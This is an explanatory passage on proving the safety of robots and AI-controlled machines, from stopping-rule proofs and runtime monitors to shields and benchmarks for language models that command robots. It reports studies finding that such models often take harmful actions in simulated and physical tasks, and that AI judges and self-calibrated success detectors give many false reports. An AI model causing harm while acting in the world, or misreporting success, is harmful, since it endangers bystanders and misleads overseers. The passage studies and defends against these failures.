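Several systems can also cause harm together, even if each one follows its rule. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) expects the interactions and feedback loops between people and machines to become a major source of harm, and argues that verifying a property of one AI system won't solve this. For example, two delivery robots could meet outside the emergency department and each stop to let the other pass, blocking the corridor. Each would comply with its distance rule, and a proof about either robot would still be correct. The hospital could add a rule that one lane must always stay clear, but neither robot could guarantee that on its own.

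## Proofs about machines that move among people

The proof about the speed limiter treated the robot as a few numbers that change once per step. A real robot also moves between steps and could hit someone then, so engineers have to combine the program with equations of motion to prove anything about collisions. They call the combination a hybrid system because the software acts at separate moments while the robot moves continuously.

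The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for such systems. It allows an equation of motion to appear in a program like any other instruction. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still at distance d. The gate makes a decision at least every t seconds. The learned model can ask for any acceleration up to A, the brakes slow the robot by at least b, and the robot never reverses. The gate passes on the learned model's request only if

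d > vt + ½At² + (v + At)²/2b,

and otherwise it brakes. The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next decision if it speeds up as much as it can. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, can accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared, has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared. Before its next decision, it can travel up to 0.31 metres and reach 1.6 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 1.28 metres, so the provable clearance is 0.31 + 1.28 = 1.59 metres. The simpler rule used so far, which ignores acceleration, would have allowed 1.43 metres, 16 centimetres too little.

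The proof uses the invariant d > v²/2b, which means the robot could still stop in time if it braked now. This is true when the robot starts, and the proof has two cases to check.

1. The robot is braking at some rate β, which is at least b. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and the stopping distance v²/2b shrinks at rate vβ/b. Since β/b is at least 1, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as d, so d stays larger.
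2. The gate has passed on a request. At any moment before the next decision, the robot has travelled no farther and is moving no faster than the clearance test allowed for. It could therefore still stop in time.

So d is always greater than v²/2b, which is never negative, and the robot never reaches the person. The first case only compares two rates of change, without solving the equations of motion. This helps with motion along curves, where the equations may have no convenient solution. The proof also holds for all positive values of t, A and b, so a hospital that buys a robot with different brakes can use the new value of b without redoing the proof.

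### Passive safety

People move, and no braking rule can stop someone from walking into a parked robot. For robots among moving obstacles, Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and Platzer therefore proved a weaker property in 2013, called passive safety. It requires that if contact occurs, the robot is at rest:

d = 0 ⟹ v = 0.

As in the separation rule described earlier, the clearance must include the distance a person could walk before the robot stops. In the example, stopping takes up to 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8 seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time, so the robot needs 1.59 + 2.7 = 4.29 metres of clearance.

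A robot that is passively safe can still stop right in front of somebody who has no time to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues also studied passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave the person enough room to stop too. If the person takes 0.7 seconds to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, they need another 1.6 metres, which raises the required clearance to 5.9 metres.

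### The same robot on a wet floor

Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the corridor, and the brakes now slow the robot by only 0.6 metres per second squared. With a person standing still ahead, the robot needs 0.31 + 2.13 = 2.44 metres. The gate still uses the old braking rate and lets the robot speed up at 1.59 metres. When braking begins, 1.28 metres are left and the speed is 1.6 metres per second. At the person, the square of the speed is

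1.6² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.28 = 1.02,

so the robot hits them at about 1.0 metre per second.

The proof is still valid, but its first case assumes that β is at least b, which is false here because β is 0.6 and b is 1.0. The stopping distance therefore shrinks more slowly than the distance to the person, and the robot runs out of room to stop. Engineers could set b to 0.6 everywhere and accept the longer clearance. If the robot can detect wet floors, they could instead have it slow to 1.17 metres per second there, and a clearance of 1.59 metres would be enough.

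### Checking the assumptions while the robot drives

In 2014, Mitsch and Platzer introduced ModelPlex, a method for checking whether a running machine still fits the model used in its proof. ModelPlex turns the model into formulas that compare successive sensor readings, and proves that the original theorem applies to any step that satisfies them. A step that violates a formula triggers a fallback such as braking.

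Some of these checks examine a command before it reaches the motors. If the learned model outputs a command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared when the limit in the proof is 0.5, the check catches it before it can cause harm.

Other checks compare what the model permitted with what has just happened, so they can detect a problem too late. Under the model, the robot should lose at least 0.2 metres per second in its first 0.2 seconds of braking, but on the wet floor it loses only 0.12. The check detects the discrepancy immediately, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can and will still hit the person. A short brake test at the entrance to the corridor would have revealed the problem early enough to help.

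A similar problem arises when someone steps out of a doorway one metre ahead. The recorded distance drops from nine metres to one in a single cycle, which the model rules out, and the robot brakes. From 1.5 metres per second it needs 1.125 metres to stop even on a dry floor, so it is still moving at 0.5 metres per second when it reaches the person. To prevent this, the robot could treat the edge of every doorway as a person who might walk out, but it would then have to slow down at every door.

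The checks can also miss a false assumption because they depend on the sensors. If the wheels lock and the robot slides, a sensor that counts wheel turns indicates that the robot has stopped, so the check finds nothing wrong with the brakes.

A related technique adjusts a risky command instead of replacing it with full braking. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI systems run experiments, describes how control barrier functions do this. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and require that it never fall too fast:

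rate of change of h ≥ −γh.

As h approaches 0, so does the permitted rate of decrease, so h never becomes negative. For the robot, h could be d − v²/2b. At 1.5 metres per second and 2 metres from the person, h is 0.875. If γ is 1 per second, the acceleration can be at most −0.42. When the learned model outputs +0.5, the program sends −0.42, the nearest permitted value, and the robot brakes gently. If γ were 3, the program would send +0.5 unchanged, and the robot would have to brake harder later.

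This guarantee assumes continuous observation and control, but laboratory equipment receives separate commands and takes time to carry them out. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a protocol that simulates and tests each operation before it runs and confirms the result afterwards. The stopping rule accounts for the same delay by including the reaction time t in the clearance.

### Aircraft that are about to collide

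ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, was one of the most demanding industrial tests of hybrid-system proofs. It warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and gives them advice such as "climb" or "do not climb", which it looks up in an enormous table. Engineers computed the table by weighing the risk of a collision against that of unnecessary alerts, so nobody had designed it to be easy to verify.

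Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues (2015) worked out the situations in which each type of advice is safe to follow. They proved that a pilot who follows the advice in those situations is never both within 500 feet horizontally and within 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. The proof assumes that the pilot responds as instructed and that the other aircraft holds its course.

A simple case shows what such a region looks like. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height and approaching each other at 800 feet per second. One pilot is advised to climb at 25 feet per second, takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climbing speed after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and takes 2.4 seconds more to gain the remaining 61 of the 100 feet it needs. In the total of about 10.6 seconds, the aircraft come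 about 8,450 feet closer. To leave a horizontal margin of 500 feet, they must therefore start at least 8,950 feet apart for the advice to be safe.

The researchers then compared the regions with the actual table. The advice was safe by their theorem in 97.7% of about 648.6 billion states. The other 15.2 billion were counterexamples. In one, the system tells the pilot not to climb, and the aircraft collide unless later advice corrects the course.

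The table gives as much room to situations that hardly ever occur as to common ones, so the 2.3% isn't the chance of bad advice on a real flight. The proof did not show that the system was safe, but the comparison gave the developers a list of specific entries to examine, many of which flight tests would probably never have reached. The 45 neural networks that Katz and colleagues analysed in *Reluplex* come from a version of this system for drones.

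### A verified stop for a nuclear robot

A learned model that steers through a building is harder to tabulate, so researchers usually verify a small program that runs alongside it. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this in *Safe-ROS* for a four-wheeled robot intended to inspect nuclear waste stores. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot. A separate, verified program monitors the laser scanner. Its one rule is that the robot must stop immediately when the program detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

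They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of another program. The model checker couldn't express time limits, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". It verified that whenever the safety program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, the safety program eventually believes that the robot has stopped.

Both halves of this property concern what the program has recorded. The proof left out the laser data, and the program itself records "stopped" right after it sends the stop command, so the theorem would hold even for a robot with no brakes. A second proof, in Dafny, shows that the program that passes commands to the wheels replaces every speed with zero while a stop request is active. That proof covers a simplified version of the program, which runs in Python.

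Both proofs also leave out speed. Given the hospital robot's brakes and reaction time, and assuming no acceleration, 5 centimetres is enough stopping distance only below about 0.17 metres per second. A hybrid-system proof would have exposed this limit, because it requires a relation between distance and speed.

Benjumea and colleagues also tested the robot in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while it was driving. It stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In simulation, the safety program intervened so often that they adjusted the navigation software. They acknowledge that the verified program and the navigation software share a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. They also point out that a robot may stop in a dangerous place, such as beside a source of radiation in a nuclear store.

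### Robots that take orders from language models

Developers now also let language models choose a robot's actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell researchers, whose policy prover Watson described, addressed this in an August 2026 research note, *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* One approach is to define the permitted actions in a proof language. *LEAP* (2026) does this in Lean, which lets a program check a learned model's proposed action before the robot tries it.

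In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez put a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates orders such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit code for gait, speed, turning and posture. A 20-bit code describes the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope and the nearest obstacle. The shield's rules use these codes. One rule limits the speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground.

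The shield, computed in advance for any sequence of conditions the surroundings might produce, replaces each action that would break a rule. In 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, the unshielded system broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the orders and 560 times when a second language model planned the route. When the planner received explanations of its mistakes, the number fell to 356. With the shield, there were no violations in any of the three set-ups. Each check took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

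The zero violation counts mainly confirm that the shield works as designed, since they were measured against the same rules it enforces. The shield also received information about whether the ground was slippery directly from the simulator. A rule like this would have protected the person on the mopped floor only if the robot's sensors had recognised the water. Rodríguez and Sánchez leave uncertain perception and tests on a physical robot to later work. They didn't derive the whole controller from the rules because, they argue, a model of terrain, contact and disturbances small enough for that would make the robot too cautious or leave out too much.

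Temporal logic, the type of formula used for such rules, is also useful for testing robots that have no shield. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tested language models from 2025 on household tasks in simulators. They used rules such as "whenever the oven is on, no paper towel is near it". They first asked the models to translate rules from English into logic. They then checked the models' plans against the correct formulas, and finally the simulated actions. The figures are for models that received descriptions in text:

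| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

The plans and the runs came from different simulators and partly different tasks, so the size of the drop is approximate. The runs included 120 short tasks on which all the models did better, so harder tasks don't explain the drop. A plan might contain the step "put the kettle on the counter" without specifying where on the counter or by what route. The models then chose coordinates, and the programs that moved the simulated robot usually had no safety check of their own.

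GPT-5 was the worst of the four models at translating rules and the best at acting safely, so how well a model translates rules is a poor guide to how safely its robot will act. When GPT-5 received camera images instead of text, its share of safe runs rose to 67.8%. Zhan and colleagues checked five runs per task, which can reveal violations but can't prove there are none. They make no claim about safety outside the simulator.

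Newer models have not removed the problem. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with physical robots, and found generally high rates of harm. Gates that review each task, each action and each irreversible step reduced the harm for all six. But another AI model makes the decisions in these gates, so their reliability has to be measured, as does that of the models they supervise.

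### Where perception enters

Every proof about the hospital robot assumes fidelity, which here means that the recorded distance to a person is never greater than the true distance. The program can't establish this because it has no access to the true distance.

For a machine with a camera, engineers would have to prove that the detector reports a person whenever one is in view. A colour image with a million pixels is a list of three million numbers. A doctor seen from behind and a white coat on a hook can give similar lists, while the same doctor at noon and at midnight gives very different ones. This is partly why nobody has the formula, mentioned earlier, that would pick out the images showing a person. The trained detector is itself a formula with millions of terms, but to prove it correct, engineers would need an independent formula to compare it with, and they have only examples that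 people have labelled.

A rule covering every obstacle that a laser scanner detects would avoid the problem, but the robot would then have to assume that any obstacle might start moving.

That assumption makes the robot much slower. The stopping rule allows it 0.73 metres per second when it is half a metre from a laundry trolley that certainly won't move. If the trolley might be a person who could set off at 1.5 metres per second, passive safety allows only about 0.02. A hospital that needs its robot to make deliveries at a useful speed will let a learned detector decide which objects can move. If the detector then mistakes a patient sitting still in a wheelchair for equipment, the robot can drive 36 times as fast beside them and still comply with the proved rule.

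Repeated observation helps less when a detector's mistakes have a common cause, as they usually do. A patient under a sheet looks the same in five consecutive images, so a detector that misses the patient in the first will probably miss them in the rest. If the mistakes were independent, a detector that misses a person in 1% of images would miss the same person five times in a row only once in 10 billion cases.

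A second learned model could check the first, but such judges make many mistakes too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for machines, describes a benchmark in which models judged from images whether a robot had succeeded at a task. The best of 13 scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In another experiment, an AI agent calibrated its own success detector on 16 attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong.

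### Bounding the risk instead

If nobody can prove that the detector always works, engineers might still prove that the robot rarely hurts anyone. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that this is the right goal for robots and cars in complicated surroundings. Let x be a scenario, such as one delivery with everything that happens on the way, and let f(x) be 1 if it ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. A traditional proof has to show that f(x) = 0 for every x. They ask instead for a proof that the average of f(x), over scenarios in the proportions in which they really occur, is below a threshold θ:

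E[f(x)] < θ.

The cited thresholds are one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Such a threshold could fall as engineers find and fix the causes of harm.

They argue for probabilistic proofs mainly on grounds of feasibility. They know of no proof that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads, despite decades of progress. A probabilistic proof can allow for a few failures, and it can use statistics where a traditional proof would have to analyse a whole neural network.

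But ordinary testing can't establish very low failure rates. At 95% confidence, n trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that a delivery robot harms someone less than once per million deliveries, a hospital would need about 3 million deliveries without an injury, more than twice the total reported for all Moxi robots by 2025. Showing that an aircraft meets its threshold would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of flying. Simulation is faster, but He and colleagues warn that it can seriously underestimate the risk if the simulated world differs from the real one.

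A hospital can save most of this effort by combining statistics with a proof. Suppose the stopping rule's assumptions hold on 99% of trips, and the proof rules out collisions on those. The hospital then has to test only the conditions on the remaining 1%, such as wet floors and people under sheets. If 3,000 trials under those conditions produce no collision, the rate there is below 0.1%, and the rate over all trips is below

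0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Testing ordinary trips would have taken 300,000 trials to show the same.

The 1% is the weak point because, to estimate it, the hospital has to know every way an assumption can fail and how often each failure occurs, and it can't run trials under conditions nobody has thought of. The proportions also change. A new cleaning schedule may double the number of wet floors, and a learned model that retrains every night may start choosing different corridors. Either change would make the earlier trials out of date.

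An average can also hide a danger to particular people. If one patient in 1,000 uses a type of wheelchair that the detector never recognises, the overall rate of harm may stay below the threshold while those patients face a high risk on every encounter. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would first have to identify the groups and then run enough trials with each one.
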